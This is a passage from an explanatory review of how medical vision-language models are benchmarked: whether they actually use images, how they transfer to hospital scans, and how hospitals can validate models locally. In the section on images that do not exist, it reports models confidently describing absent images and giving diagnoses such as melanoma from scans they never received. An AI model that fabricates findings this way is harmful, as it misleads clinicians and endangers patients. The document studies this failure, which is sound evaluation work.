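|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3 | 51.7 | 135.0 |
| o3 | 76.7 | 52.5 | 129.2 |
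| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8 | 47.5 | 128.3 |
| o4-mini | 71.7 | 37.5 | 109.2 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 41.7 | 78.3 |

GPT-5 must have switched from the old correct answer to the new one on at least 35% of the questions. With only 40 questions, o4-mini's 9-point excess could be due to chance, and GPT-4o's figures are compatible with either view. Accuracy may have fallen because, for example, the new images are harder to read, a possibility Gu and colleagues acknowledge, or because the models remembered the published answers.

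A model can also use an image without reading it. If it was trained on a journal's picture with the diagnosis beside it, it might recognise that picture but be unable to diagnose another patient with the same disease.

Small open models seem to use images much less effectively. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested models with seven billion parameters on 400 questions from four medical benchmarks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 56.5% right with the real image, 43.5% with a blank grey one, 43.8% with the pieces of the image shuffled and 34.5% with no image.

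Most of the questions in three of the four sets need only a yes or no, and the fourth set has four options, so guessing would give roughly 44%. For this model, the text was therefore of practically no help, yet the plain ratio is 0.77 with the blank image and 0.61 with none. (An accuracy below the guessing rate suggests that it often gave no usable answer when the image was missing.)

The average also leaves out much of the image's effect. Scrambling the image lowered Qwen's accuracy by a net 13 points. Qwen got 14% of the questions right only with the scrambled image, so it must have got about 27% right only with the real one. The real image therefore changed whether Qwen was right on about 41% of the questions, and in a third of those it turned a right answer into a wrong one.

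Training on image questions does not necessarily improve a model's reading of images. A version of Qwen trained on 23,000 such questions scored 58.8% with images, hardly more than before, but its score without images rose to 54.8%. Some of that rise may only reflect fewer unusable answers.

Zafar and colleagues trained Qwen with a reward for changing its answer when they replaced the image with a similar one that had a different correct answer. Accuracy with the real images rose by 6.7 points, though some of the training material came from the benchmarks used for testing. But the retrained model gave the same answer to the real and the scrambled image in 70% of cases, compared with 52% for the original Qwen.

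In a larger test, swapping in a similar-looking image lowered models' scores by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. This is weaker evidence that the models neglect medical images than it appears, because the swap was less strict than in Gu and colleagues' test. A program chose an image whose own question had a different answer, but the answer to the original question could still be the same for both images. For example, two chest X-rays may both show an enlarged heart, even if one came with a question about the heart and the other with a question about fluid.

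### Descriptions of images that do not exist

A model can describe an image it was never given, so its explanation can't settle whether it used the image. Asadi and colleagues asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models 200 questions about images without supplying any images. On average, the models confidently described visual details in over 60% of their answers. With the extra instructions researchers often add in benchmark tests, most models did so in 90% to 100% of their answers.

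When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to make diagnoses from non-existent scans, skin photographs and heart tracings, it reported disease more often than normal findings. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If an upload fails in a hospital, the model could therefore write a plausible report on an image it never received.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) examined the internal signals of two open models. They labelled an answer suspect if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image. They then trained simple classifiers to detect suspect answers from the model's internal signals when the image was present. The best classifiers, which compared two answers to near-identical questions about the same image, were right for 96% to 97% of pairs from VQA-RAD and 71% to 76%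 of pairs from MedXpertQA.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that a model may either answer from the text alone or form an internal representation of visual content that isn't in the image. If they are right, removing clues from a benchmark's text would prevent only the first. This is still a hypothesis, and the label behind it is uncertain, because a model may also give the same answer twice when it has read the image correctly and the text happens to point to the same diagnosis.

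### Images without text, and newer models

In *Multimodal Large Language Models Challenge NEJM Image Challenge*, models were significantly more accurate with image and text than with the image alone. This doesn't show that they read images poorly, because the text includes the patient's history, which is real clinical information. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026) found a larger contrast in ten models tested on low back pain. They answered 88.4% of the text questions correctly but did poorly when diagnosing from images alone. The image part was exploratory and used different tasks, so the contrast doesn't show how much the images themselves contributed.

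Text can also mislead a model that could answer correctly from the image alone. Mercor (2026), a company that supplies expert-written training data, describes a question about a skin condition in a wrestler from a rural area. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models wrongly chose doxycycline, for Lyme disease, on every run. When Mercor removed the description and kept only the image, the six models it tested chose the right answer in 21 of 30 runs. One question isn't enough to tell how common this problem is, but an image-removal test would miss it because such a test detects only text that helps a model.

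There are few results for models from the second half of 2026. The research group saillab (2026) ran image-reliance tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, but only on a selection of the 500 hardest questions, and it warns that the resulting rates do not represent the whole benchmark. It repeated the test only for GPT-5 mini, so there is no estimate of how much the newer models' answers would vary between identical runs.

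## Transfer to hospital images and other patient data

Even a model that reads a benchmark's images may fail on a hospital's scans. Many benchmark images come from journals and teaching collections, where an author has already done part of the radiologist's work by finding the abnormality and choosing the view that shows it best.

### A journal figure and a hospital study

Here is how an invented patient with a small lung tumour might appear in each place.

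| | Journal figure | Hospital study |
|---|---|---|
| Images | One CT slice, cropped, with an arrow | About 300 slices, four of which show the tumour |
| Shades of grey | 256 | About 4,000 |
| Earlier scans | Usually none | A CT from two years ago, when the tumour was smaller |
| Text | A caption that names the finding | A request: "cough 6/52, ?cause" |
| Other patients | Nearly all have something worth publishing | Many are normal |

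The number of slices alone makes the hospital's task harder. Suppose a model correctly passes 99% of normal slices when it sees them one at a time. On a normal scan of 300 slices it will raise three false alarms on average. If its errors were independent, only 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5% of normal scans would come through without one. (Neighbouring slices look alike, so the errors would cluster and the true share would be higher.)

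The loss of grey levels matters because of how people display a CT scan. The scanner measures density in Hounsfield units (HU), where air is about −1,000 and water is 0. A screen can't usefully show the whole range, so the viewer picks a window with centre *L* and width *W*, and the software calculates

*grey = 255 · (HU − L + W/2) / W*,

with everything below 0 shown as black and everything above 255 as white. A common window for soft tissue has *L* = 40 and *W* = 400, which makes everything below −160 HU black. Healthy lung at −850 and hazy, inflamed lung at −600 then look the same. A radiologist switches windows while reading. The author of a figure has already picked the right one, but a hospital that exports its scans as ordinary pictures has to choose before anyone knows what the scan shows.

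### Training on figures and captions

PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, contains millions of figures with captions, and developers have used them to train medical image models. One such model, BiomedCLIP, learned from 15 million pairs. The usual method computes an embedding *u* for each image and *v* for each caption, and minimises

*−log [ exp(uᵢ · vᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ · vⱼ / τ) ]*,

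where *i* is one pair, *j* runs over all the captions in the same batch, and *τ* sets how strongly the loss punishes near misses. The loss is small if each image is closer to its own caption than to the others. When the other captions describe skin rashes and microscope slides, recognising a chest CT is enough, and the tumour hardly matters. Captions also rarely list what is normal, as a radiology report does. The model therefore learns from the authors' choice of slice, window and patient, and gets little practice at finding an abnormality that nobody has pointed out.

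*MMBU* (D'Cunha, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such training carries over to other images. The benchmark draws on 410 existing datasets, from X-rays to electron microscopy, and leaves out datasets taken from the literature because medical models have often trained on them. LLaVA-Med, one of the first chat models trained on a broad collection of figures and captions, is based on the general model LLaVA-1.5. It scored lower than LLaVA-1.5 on all three types of multiple-choice classification but slightly higher on several other tasks. Unusable answers, which the benchmark counts as wrong, may explain some of the drop in classification, as with some of the medical text models described earlier.

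Newer medical models did better, but their gains on older benchmarks were a poor guide to their performance on the new one. All the medical versions that D'Cunha and colleagues compared beat their general counterparts on three older sets, PathVQA, VQA-RAD and SLAKE. On the corresponding parts of the new benchmark, OctoMed was better than its counterpart, MedGemma was about level and the two Lingshu models were worse. Medical models are often trained on the older sets' training questions, which could explain this, though the old and new sets also differ in other ways.

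The leading models of autumn 2026 also scored low on the benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 45.3% across its eight tasks, GPT-6 Astra 42.5% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 40.4%. The tasks include drawing a box around a structure, which nearly all models do very badly, so these averages don't mean that the models misread more than half of all medical images.

All nine models in a further comparison scored lower on the benchmark's private questions than on its public ones. GPT-6.1 Sol, for instance, scored 33.8% on the public questions and 29.8% on the private ones. "Private" only means that the researchers withheld the questions, so the gap does not measure a loss between public and hospital images. The private questions also come from a different mix of sources. The researchers excluded blurry images and converted hospital formats to ordinary picture files, so the benchmark's images are closer to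 those in a hospital's archive than journal figures are, but still differ from them.

### Models tested on clinical scans

Training on a hospital's own scans avoids relying on images selected by a journal. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Hollon, 2026) describes Neuro-VL, a model trained on nearly a million brain and spine imaging studies from routine care. It reads complete examinations and can compare a patient's successive scans. On internal and international data, it outperformed leading general models and specialised medical ones at diagnosing, locating and describing abnormalities, and at writing full radiology reports.

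Neuro-VL's lead over other models on international data suggests that it learned more than the practices of a single health system. The lead doesn't show how much its performance fell abroad, because a model can still outscore others when its own score drops. If its written reports score lower at a second hospital, part of the drop could reflect how radiologists there prefer to phrase their reports.

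Models can also answer from the text when they are given real hospital images. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), four systems left about half of their correct answers unchanged when researchers swapped a hospital chest X-ray for one with the opposite label.

### Radiology's Last Exam

Unpublished cases at least make it unlikely that a model has seen the image before. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) used 50 difficult cases, which two specialists chose from those contributed by radiologists at several institutions. A reverse image search found no copies online. Readers saw an X-ray, CT or MRI image and had to name the single most specific diagnosis, without a patient history or a list of options. A partly correct answer earned half a point.

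| Readers | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83 |
| Radiology trainees | 45 |
| GPT-5 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 |
| o3 | 23 |
| Grok 4 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 |

The trainees' reported overall accuracy is doubtful because their published accuracies of 57% for CT, 58% for MRI and 53% for X-ray average to 56% over the 50 cases. GPT-5 scored lower than the trainees by either figure.

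GPT-5 had scored 80.9% on the cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but the 51-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of moving from a journal to a hospital. The journal questions offered five options and often some history, while Datta and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases. They also excluded cases with a broad range of possible diagnoses and those that needed several types of scan. A RadLE case is therefore much like an unpublished journal figure. It tests expert recognition, and a model's score on such cases is weak evidence of how it would perform on mostly routine scans.

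The scores went out of date within months. CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reports that Google's next model overtook the trainees on the same 50 cases with the same prompt. RadLE 2.0 has 200 cases, and 16 models were tested on it in 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and nearly matched the radiologists.

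The radiologists kept a clear lead on the main measure, with 988.7 of 2,000 points against 758 for the best model, Claude Fable 5. A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Two readers who each diagnose 80 of the 200 cases correctly, at ten points a case, can therefore get very different scores. One who answers every case with full confidence ends with 800 − 1,200 = −400 points. One who answers only 100 cases, also with full confidence, and says "I don't know" to the rest ends with 800 − 200 = 600. Unlike the first reader, the second also gives a hospital some indication of which cases need a radiologist.

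The Decoder adds that open models and models trained for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. These are the models a hospital could most easily run on its own machines.

### Learning to recognise the hospital

A classifier can also score well by recognising where an image came from. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two institutions but only 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

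Pneumonia was present in about 34% of the Mount Sinai images and 1% of the NIH ones, so the hospital was a strong clue to the diagnosis. Around 92% of the pneumonia cases in the combined test set came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the images without pneumonia. A program that couldn't detect pneumonia, but flagged every Mount Sinai image and no NIH image, would therefore catch about 92% of the pneumonia cases and correctly pass 80% of the other images. Its AUC would be the average of those two shares, (0.92 + 0.80)/2 = 0.86, which is higher than the network's result in Indiana.

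The network could have used this clue, because a similar network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the images. Details such as the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient differ between hospitals. Zech and colleagues also varied the frequency of pneumonia at the same two hospitals. Making it ten times as common at one as at the other raised the score on images from these training hospitals, but not on images from Indiana.

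Later models still pick up such differences. D'Cunha and colleagues cite studies in which biomedical image-and-text models remained sensitive to the scanner, the imaging protocol and the institution. In 2025, Edwin de Jong and colleagues tested ten pathology models for tissue slides and found that all strongly encoded which medical centre a slide came from. Biological features outweighed centre-related ones in only one model, and only slightly.

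A model can encode which hospital an image came from without using that information for a diagnosis. The shortcut Zech reported arose because disease was much more common at one source than at the other, and training on many hospitals with similar rates would make it less useful. Models trained on journal figures might learn a different shortcut, since a cropped picture with an arrow nearly always shows disease. A hospital could test this conjecture by showing a model the same normal scan twice, once as stored and once as a cropped figure with an arrow.

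### What poor image quality costs

Patient movement, old scanners and low radiation doses also reduce the quality of hospital images. In *MedQ-Deg*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect by damaging images from existing benchmarks in 18 ways while keeping the questions and correct answers the same. For each kind of damage, three radiologists set a mild level, at which the diagnostic features remain intact, and a severe level, at which diagnosis is difficult but possible. Forty models answered multiple-choice questions about seven types of image. The table averages the results over both levels of damage.

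| Type of damage | Accuracy, % | Loss against the clean image, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 63.5 | 2.0 |
| Low resolution and blur | 59.2 | 3.0 |
| Noise | 57.1 | 3.2 |
| Motion | 59.8 | 4.6 |
| Scanner artefacts | 54.2 | 5.4 |
| All types | 58.8 | 3.6 |

The average loss of 3.6 points is modest, although Liu and colleagues describe a severe collapse in accuracy. Even if mild damage had caused no loss, the average loss from severe damage would be only about seven points. Medical training gave no protection, since medical and commercial models each lost 3.6 points and general open models lost 3.7. The radiologists had removed images in which the damage hid the answer, so the result doesn't cover scans so damaged that a hospital would have to repeat them.

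The ranking of the models barely changed on 2,000 real poor-quality images. This supports using artificial damage to compare models, but it can't confirm the size of the loss because the real images have no clean versions for comparison.

The other main finding is that the models remained overconfident. Liu and colleagues asked each question ten times and measured confidence by how consistently a model gave the same answer,

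*C = 1 − H / log K*, with *H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ*,

where *K* is the number of options and *pᵢ* the share of the ten answers that went to option *i*. They then subtracted accuracy from average confidence and treated zero as perfect calibration. These two quantities aren't on the same scale. If a model chooses one of four options eight times and another twice, *C* is 0.64. When such answers are right 80% of the time, the model is well calibrated, but the formula gives −0.16.

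A widening gap still shows that confidence fell less than accuracy. The gap widened for all the models, and the paper calls this an "AI Dunning-Kruger Effect", after the tendency of unskilled people to overrate themselves. But this criterion is easy to meet. A model whose confidence fell by three points while its accuracy fell by four would meet it, even though the model had mostly adjusted to the worse image.

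Models are also unreliable when asked to judge image quality. *Can MLLMs Perceive and Describe Medical Image Quality Beyond Scores?* (2025) found that 23 models did clearly worse than human experts, especially at detecting mild damage. A hospital therefore can't rely on a model to reject a poor scan.

### Following single cases until the image is black

An average can't show what happens to a case that a model had answered correctly and confidently. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (Hao and Floresca, 2026) followed such cases through 14 increasing levels of noise or blur, ending with a completely black image. The models could also answer that they didn't know. The test used photographs of the retina and of skin lesions, and yes-or-no questions from VQA-RAD.

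The study tested three models, but only MedGemma gave enough confident, correct answers to track, between 33% and 59% on the clean images. LLaVA-Med was almost never confident on any of the three datasets, and Ovis either declined to answer or had low confidence.

Hao and Floresca set a boundary at the first level of damage where the share of confident right answers fell to what always giving the most common answer would achieve. At that boundary, MedGemma still gave a diagnosis or a yes-or-no answer in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and the kind of damage. They call this behaviour "mirage", whether or not the answer is right.

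That definition makes some of the rates look worse than they are. With two possible answers, the more common one makes up at least half of the sample, so the boundary can fall at a level where the model is still confident and correct in nearly half of the cases. Those answers count as mirages even if the model can still detect the features it needs. A rate of 50% on the yes-or-no questions could therefore be made up entirely of correct answers. The black image is a clearer test because any diagnosis based on it is unsupported.

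Simple classifiers could predict from MedGemma's internal signals whether it would answer or abstain at the boundary, with an AUC of 0.895 to 0.994. A hospital would need to know whether the image was good enough, which this result doesn't establish.

### How seldom developers test for robustness

Most developers have not published the tests that would settle these questions. In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (2025), Xian, Baker and colleagues examined just over 50 foundation models, which are large models meant to serve as a basis for many tasks, and looked for any evidence that performance holds when the data change.

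| Evidence of robustness | Share of models, % |
|---|---|
| None | 31.4 |
| Similar performance on several datasets | 33.3 |
| Data from external sites | 9.8 |
| Deliberately shifted data | 5.9 |
| Synthetic data | 3.9 |

The percentages are consistent with a total of 51 models, which would mean that only five were tested on data from an external site. Xian and colleagues point out that good results on several datasets are weaker evidence, because it is usually unclear how the datasets are related. Two public collections may share a hospital, a type of scanner or even patients. Untested models may still transfer well, but the survey did not measure how well any of the models transfer.

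A July 2026 review, summarised in TranSpread's *Medical imaging foundation models face the clinical reality test* (2026), found that the evidence for imaging models still comes largely from public benchmarks, past patients' data and controlled settings. The review also warns that a dataset's size can mislead, since a million image patches may come from a few hundred patients. If patches from one patient appear in both the training and the test data, the test doesn't measure how well the model works on new patients.

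### Heart tracings, tissue slides and laboratory values

In 2024, Che Liu and colleagues trained a model on electrocardiograms (ECGs) and their written reports from the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC data. Without further training, the model classified German and Chinese ECGs with an average AUC of about 0.75. Some of what it learned clearly transfers, but without the same test on new Boston ECGs, we don't know how much performance dropped.

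The test of ten pathology models shows that slide models encode the medical centre a slide came from, so there is reason to expect them to perform worse at a new centre. The test doesn't measure how often a model that answers questions about slides would make mistakes there.

Laboratory values raise a more basic problem, because hospitals use different codes and units. A creatinine of 1.9 mg/dL in an American record is 168 µmol/L in a British one. In 2022 Kyunghoon Hur and colleagues replaced each database's internal codes with text descriptions, which allowed small, purpose-built prediction models trained on one American intensive-care database to run on another. No published study appears to have tested whether a current general model that reads laboratory series alongside notes keeps its accuracy at a second hospital.

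## Testing a model on local data

If no published study covers a hospital's kind of data, the hospital has to test candidate models itself. Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026) put "local" first among their five principles for evaluating AI in healthcare. Most of the method comes from ordinary diagnostic research. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to language models.

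In the hypothetical example used throughout this section, a hospital wants a model to flag its chest CT reports that recommend a follow-up scan for a lung nodule, so that a nurse can check that someone has booked the scan. About 5% of the reports contain such a recommendation.

### The task and the costly errors

A missed recommendation could delay a cancer diagnosis by a year, while a false flag takes up two minutes of the nurse's time. Accuracy counts the two errors equally, so a model that never flagged anything would score 95%.

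The hospital should therefore set two minimums before it sees any results, say 80% for sensitivity and 90% for specificity. *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort* describes the standard approach, in which a test passes only if it exceeds both. If one model catches more nodules and another raises fewer false alarms, staff without set minimums will be tempted to pick the measure that favours the model they already like.

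The model should also receive only information that would be available when it is used. McKinney and colleagues give the example of a test on sepsis in which the record already includes the antibiotics used to treat it. If the score falls sharply when the hospital removes everything recorded after the moment of decision, the earlier score depended on that later information.

### How many reports to sample

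To estimate a share *p* to within a margin *w* at 95% confidence, one needs about

*n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / w²*

independent cases. For an expected accuracy of 85% and a margin of five points, this is 3.84 · 0.85 · 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 196 reports. A margin of three points takes 545.

The reports should be recent, and either consecutive or randomly chosen. If colleagues suggest cases, they will pick memorable ones and leave out the doubtful reports that are common in an ordinary week. One sign of this is a share of positive reports far from the hospital's usual 5%.

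Several reports on one patient provide less information than the same number on different patients. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a correction for this, which amounts to multiplying the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* when every patient contributes *m* reports and results for the same patient have a correlation of *ρ*. With four reports per patient and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2.5, so 196 reports provide as much information as 78 from different patients, and the margin of error grows from five points to eight. On one reading benchmark with many questions per passage, Miller found that the uncorrected standard error was a third of the corrected one. Using one report per patient avoids the problem.

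A sample-size calculation can also make a sample look adequate when it is too small. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) assumed a large effect size (0.5) and arrived at 52 discharge summaries. The same formula gives about 1,300 for an effect size of 0.1. With 52 documents, an accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points.

Estimating sensitivity takes many more reports, because only the positive ones count towards it. To estimate a sensitivity of 85% to within five points, the hospital needs 196 positive reports. If 5% of reports are positive, it has to label 196 / 0.05 = 3,920 randomly sampled reports to find them. (The method is Buderer's, and *Training of Field-Workers for Rapid Assessment of Scabies Prevalence* gives the formulas.) At two minutes a report, that takes each reader 131 hours.

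The formula is an approximation and slightly underestimates the number of cases needed. *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* (Bujang, 2023) used exact intervals and found that the same margin and prevalence require 3,160 cases for a sensitivity of 90% and 5,280 for 80%. The approximate formula gives about 2,770 and 4,920.

### Enriched samples

The hospital can save most of this labour by deliberately including more positive reports. With 196 positive and 196 negative ones, it would know both sensitivity and specificity to within about five points. But precision depends on how common positive reports are, as with the pneumonia flags on the ward and in the clinic:

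*precision = sπ / [sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)]*,

where *s* is sensitivity, *c* specificity and *π* the share of positive reports. Take a model with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Enriched sample, half positive | Ordinary reports, 5% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 94% | 47% |
| F1 score | 0.89 | 0.61 |

The nurse would find that half the flags are false, although the rate in the test was one in eighteen. The hospital can estimate the local rate in advance by putting its own prevalence of 5% into the formula.

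Finding the positive reports is harder. Suppose that 1,000 of 20,000 reports are positive and that a search for "nodule" and "follow-up" finds 900 of them. The other 100 use different words, such as "suggest interval CT". If the model catches 90% of the 900 and 40% of the 100, its true sensitivity is 85%, but a sample taken only from the search results would give an estimate of about 90%.

To notice this, the hospital must also label some of the reports that the search did not return. If there are 18,500 of those, a random sample of 600 will contain about three positive reports. Three are enough to show that the search misses some positive reports, but far too few to measure how well the model does on them.

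### Labelling rules and two readers

Readers will label borderline reports differently unless the hospital has written rules for them. The rules should cover, for example, whether "consider repeat CT" counts as a recommendation, and whether a follow-up scan for pneumonia counts if it would also show the nodule. It helps to label 50 reports as a trial, revise the rules, and leave those 50 out of the test.

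Two people should then label every report independently, without seeing the model's answers, and a third should decide where they differ. Their raw agreement can be misleading. Say that both flag the same 6 of 200 reports and each also flags 4 that the other doesn't. They agree on 96% of the reports, but on only 6 of the 14 that either of them flagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

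*κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)*,

where *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* the agreement expected by chance. Each reader flags 5%, so *pₑ* = 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, and *κ* = (0.96 − 0.905) / 0.095 = 0.58. If most of the disagreements involve the same phrase, a rule is missing. If they are scattered, the readers are probably tired or hurried.

Wrong labels also limit the score a model can reach. If one in ten of the reports labelled positive is really negative, a perfect model will have a measured sensitivity of 90%.

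### Fixing the prompt on separate cases

Staff should write and revise the prompt on separate labelled reports from other patients, and not use the test reports until the prompt is final. Otherwise they create their own adaptivity gap. Suppose ten prompts, each with a true accuracy of 85%, are each tried on 100 reports. If their errors were independent, the best would score about 90% by chance. When the prompts are tried on the same reports, their errors partly overlap, so the inflation is smaller, but accuracy will still drop on new reports.

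McKinney and colleagues advise using one fixed version of the model and sending each case in a separate request, so that earlier cases can't influence later answers. They also suggest settings that reduce randomness, such as a low *temperature*, which makes a model choose its most probable words more often. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to make the results less noisy.

In Miller's example of a true-or-false test, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At the normal temperature, the variance of a single score is 1/12 from differences between questions plus 1/6 from randomness in the answers. At temperature zero, differences between questions account for all of the variance. The total is 1/4 in both cases, but repeating the test reduces only the part due to randomness. With four answers per question at the normal temperature,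 the variance falls to 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8, so 200 questions answered four times give as precise a score as 400 answered once.

Repeated runs will help less on reports where the model nearly always gives the same answer. But they usually cost much less than labelling more reports, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that randomness in the answers typically adds more noise than the choice of questions. The hospital must first average the four results for each report, because 800 answers to 200 reports are not 800 independent cases. It should test at the temperature setting it will use.

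### Comparing models on the same reports

Suppose model A is right on 352 of 400 reports (88%) and model B on 336 (84%). If each had been tested on a different set of 400, the four-point difference would have a margin of error of 4.8 points and could easily be due to chance.

Now suppose that they read the same 400. Both are right on 326 and both wrong on 38. Only A is right on 26, and only B on 10. The 364 reports on which they did equally well no longer add noise, and the standard error of the difference is

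*SE = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n = √(36 − 16²/400) / 400 = 1.5 points*,

where *b* and *c* are the 26 and the 10. The margin is now 2.9 points, so A is probably better. With separate reports, the same margin would take almost 1,100 for each model. Pairing saves this much because models tend to find the same reports difficult.

McNemar's test, which also applies to parallel items, uses only the 36 reports on which the models differ. A split of 26 to 10 gives a p-value of 0.011. The program described in *evalci* (2026) calculates the p-value exactly when fewer than 25 cases differ and approximates it otherwise.

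Testing many models weakens such a result. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by that number minus one, and so on. If the comparison of A with B had the smallest of five p-values, its p-value would rise to about 0.06.

*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) is a good example of such a comparison. It used 1,664 questions about patients' records and exact McNemar tests with the Holm correction. It also reworded each question to check whether the answers stayed the same. Some models answered only 955 of the questions, and others needed more graphics memory than was available. A hospital should compare models only on the cases that all of them attempted, and it may find at this stage that its preferred model won't run on its machines.

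### Subgroups and later changes

McKinney and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which subgroups to report, such as those defined by age, sex or ethnicity. For the CT reports, these would also include the scanner site and whether a trainee wrote the report. Subgroups are usually too small to give precise results. If 40 of 400 reports come from one site, an accuracy of 85% there has a margin of error of 11 percentage points. Only about two of the 40 will be positive, so even 100% sensitivity would be too little evidence that the model reliably detects positive reports from that site. The hospital needs to sample more reports from any subgroup that matters.

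After a change of model, the hospital can run the old test reports again and compare the two versions' answers to each report. It first needs to know how much the answers vary when the model stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a check of this kind, comparing two sets of answers from the same model. If 12 of 400 flags differ between two runs of the old version, 14 differences after an update mean little, while 40 would need explaining. The paper also cites work by Messing, who found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. At that rate, a stated margin of 5 points should be about 8 to 12.5.

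A change of record system calls for a fresh sample of reports, because the old ones don't contain the new templates. Fresh reports also guard against contamination if the company behind the model trains it on what users send.

### When a model may do the scoring

A simple program can score a yes-or-no flag by comparing it with the label. Summaries and letters need a judge, and clinicians' time is expensive. A second language model may reasonably score summaries and letters if, on the hospital's own task, it agrees with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with one another.

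*Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia, Sidulova and Badano, 2025) reviews some judges that have reached this level. One of them, VeriFact, checks each sentence of a hospital summary against the record. On summaries written by a language model, it agreed with the reference labels 93% of the time, compared with 85% agreement between individual readers. On summaries written by people, it agreed with the labels only 67% of the time, so a judge that does well on one kind of text still needs to be tested on others.

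The judge's errors carry over into the score. Say that 10% of a model's summaries contain a serious error, and that the judge detects 80% of the faulty summaries but also rejects 10% of the sound ones. It will report an error rate of 0.8 · 10 + 0.1 · 90 = 17%. For a better model with a true rate of 5%, it will report 13.5%, so a difference of 5 points shrinks to 3.5. If *q* is the reported rate, *s* the judge's sensitivity and *c* its specificity, the true rate is

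*(q − 1 + c) / (s + c − 1)*,

which gives back the 10% and the 5%. This works only if the judge makes the same errors with both models. Garcia and colleagues warn that judges can favour longer answers, answers in a certain position, and answers from the same model as the judge. The hospital can shorten some answers without removing content, swap their order, and use a judge from another company.

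To learn *s* and *c*, clinicians have to grade a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. A random sample of 200 summaries would include about 20 faulty ones, and if the judge caught 16 of them, its sensitivity could be anywhere from 56% to 94%. It is better to add summaries with known errors, including omissions. A judge that only checks whether the record supports each statement will pass a summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy.

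The clinicians' grades need checking too. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, reviewed 71 studies with human graders and found that panels mostly had five members or fewer, with subjective judgements and no standard criteria. In MedHELM, the clinicians agreed with one another so little that the jury of models matching them is only weak evidence that the jury grades well. If two clinicians disagree on what a serious error is, the hospital has to revise the criteria before it automates the grading.

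### Does a good local result justify deployment?

Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, that benchmarks should only help to find candidate models and should never justify deployment. They write that many health AI systems that were accurate on past records failed in practice, while others with modest scores brought clinical benefit. They call for more prospective studies, which follow a system forward in time where it is used.

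Their argument also applies to the local test, which is itself a benchmark. It can show whether the flags are right, but not whether the nurse acts on them or patients get their scans sooner.

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) recommends writing such gaps down. It distinguishes *task assumptions*, which can be checked against samples of what people ask and what the model answers, from *outcome assumptions*, which depend on what people do afterwards. A benchmark's makers would answer a few factual questions about it on a form called a BenchmarkCard, and each user would then note whether the answers hold locally. For the invented CT test, a card might look like this.

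| Question on the card | Type | In the test | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the examples? | Task | The hospital's radiologists | The same |
| Do they contain all the information needed? | Task | Yes, each report is complete | Not if a later addendum cancels the scan |
| Is the model's output the final decision? | Outcome | Yes | No, the nurse decides |
| What does the test measure? | Outcome | Correct flags | Scans that take place on time |

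*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence for testing a model on local data. In this experiment, 1,298 people in the UK received short medical scenarios and were asked what condition might be the cause and what kind of care to seek. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the control group. Neither MedQA scores nor tests with simulated patients predicted these results well.

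Raman and colleagues divide the fall in accuracy from 95% to 34% into three parts. Accuracy dropped to 83% when the models received participants' own descriptions in a single message, and to 64% in a conversation. The researchers attribute the remaining 30 points to the participants' decisions, which no benchmark could have measured. They acknowledge that the split between the first two parts depends on the order of the steps.

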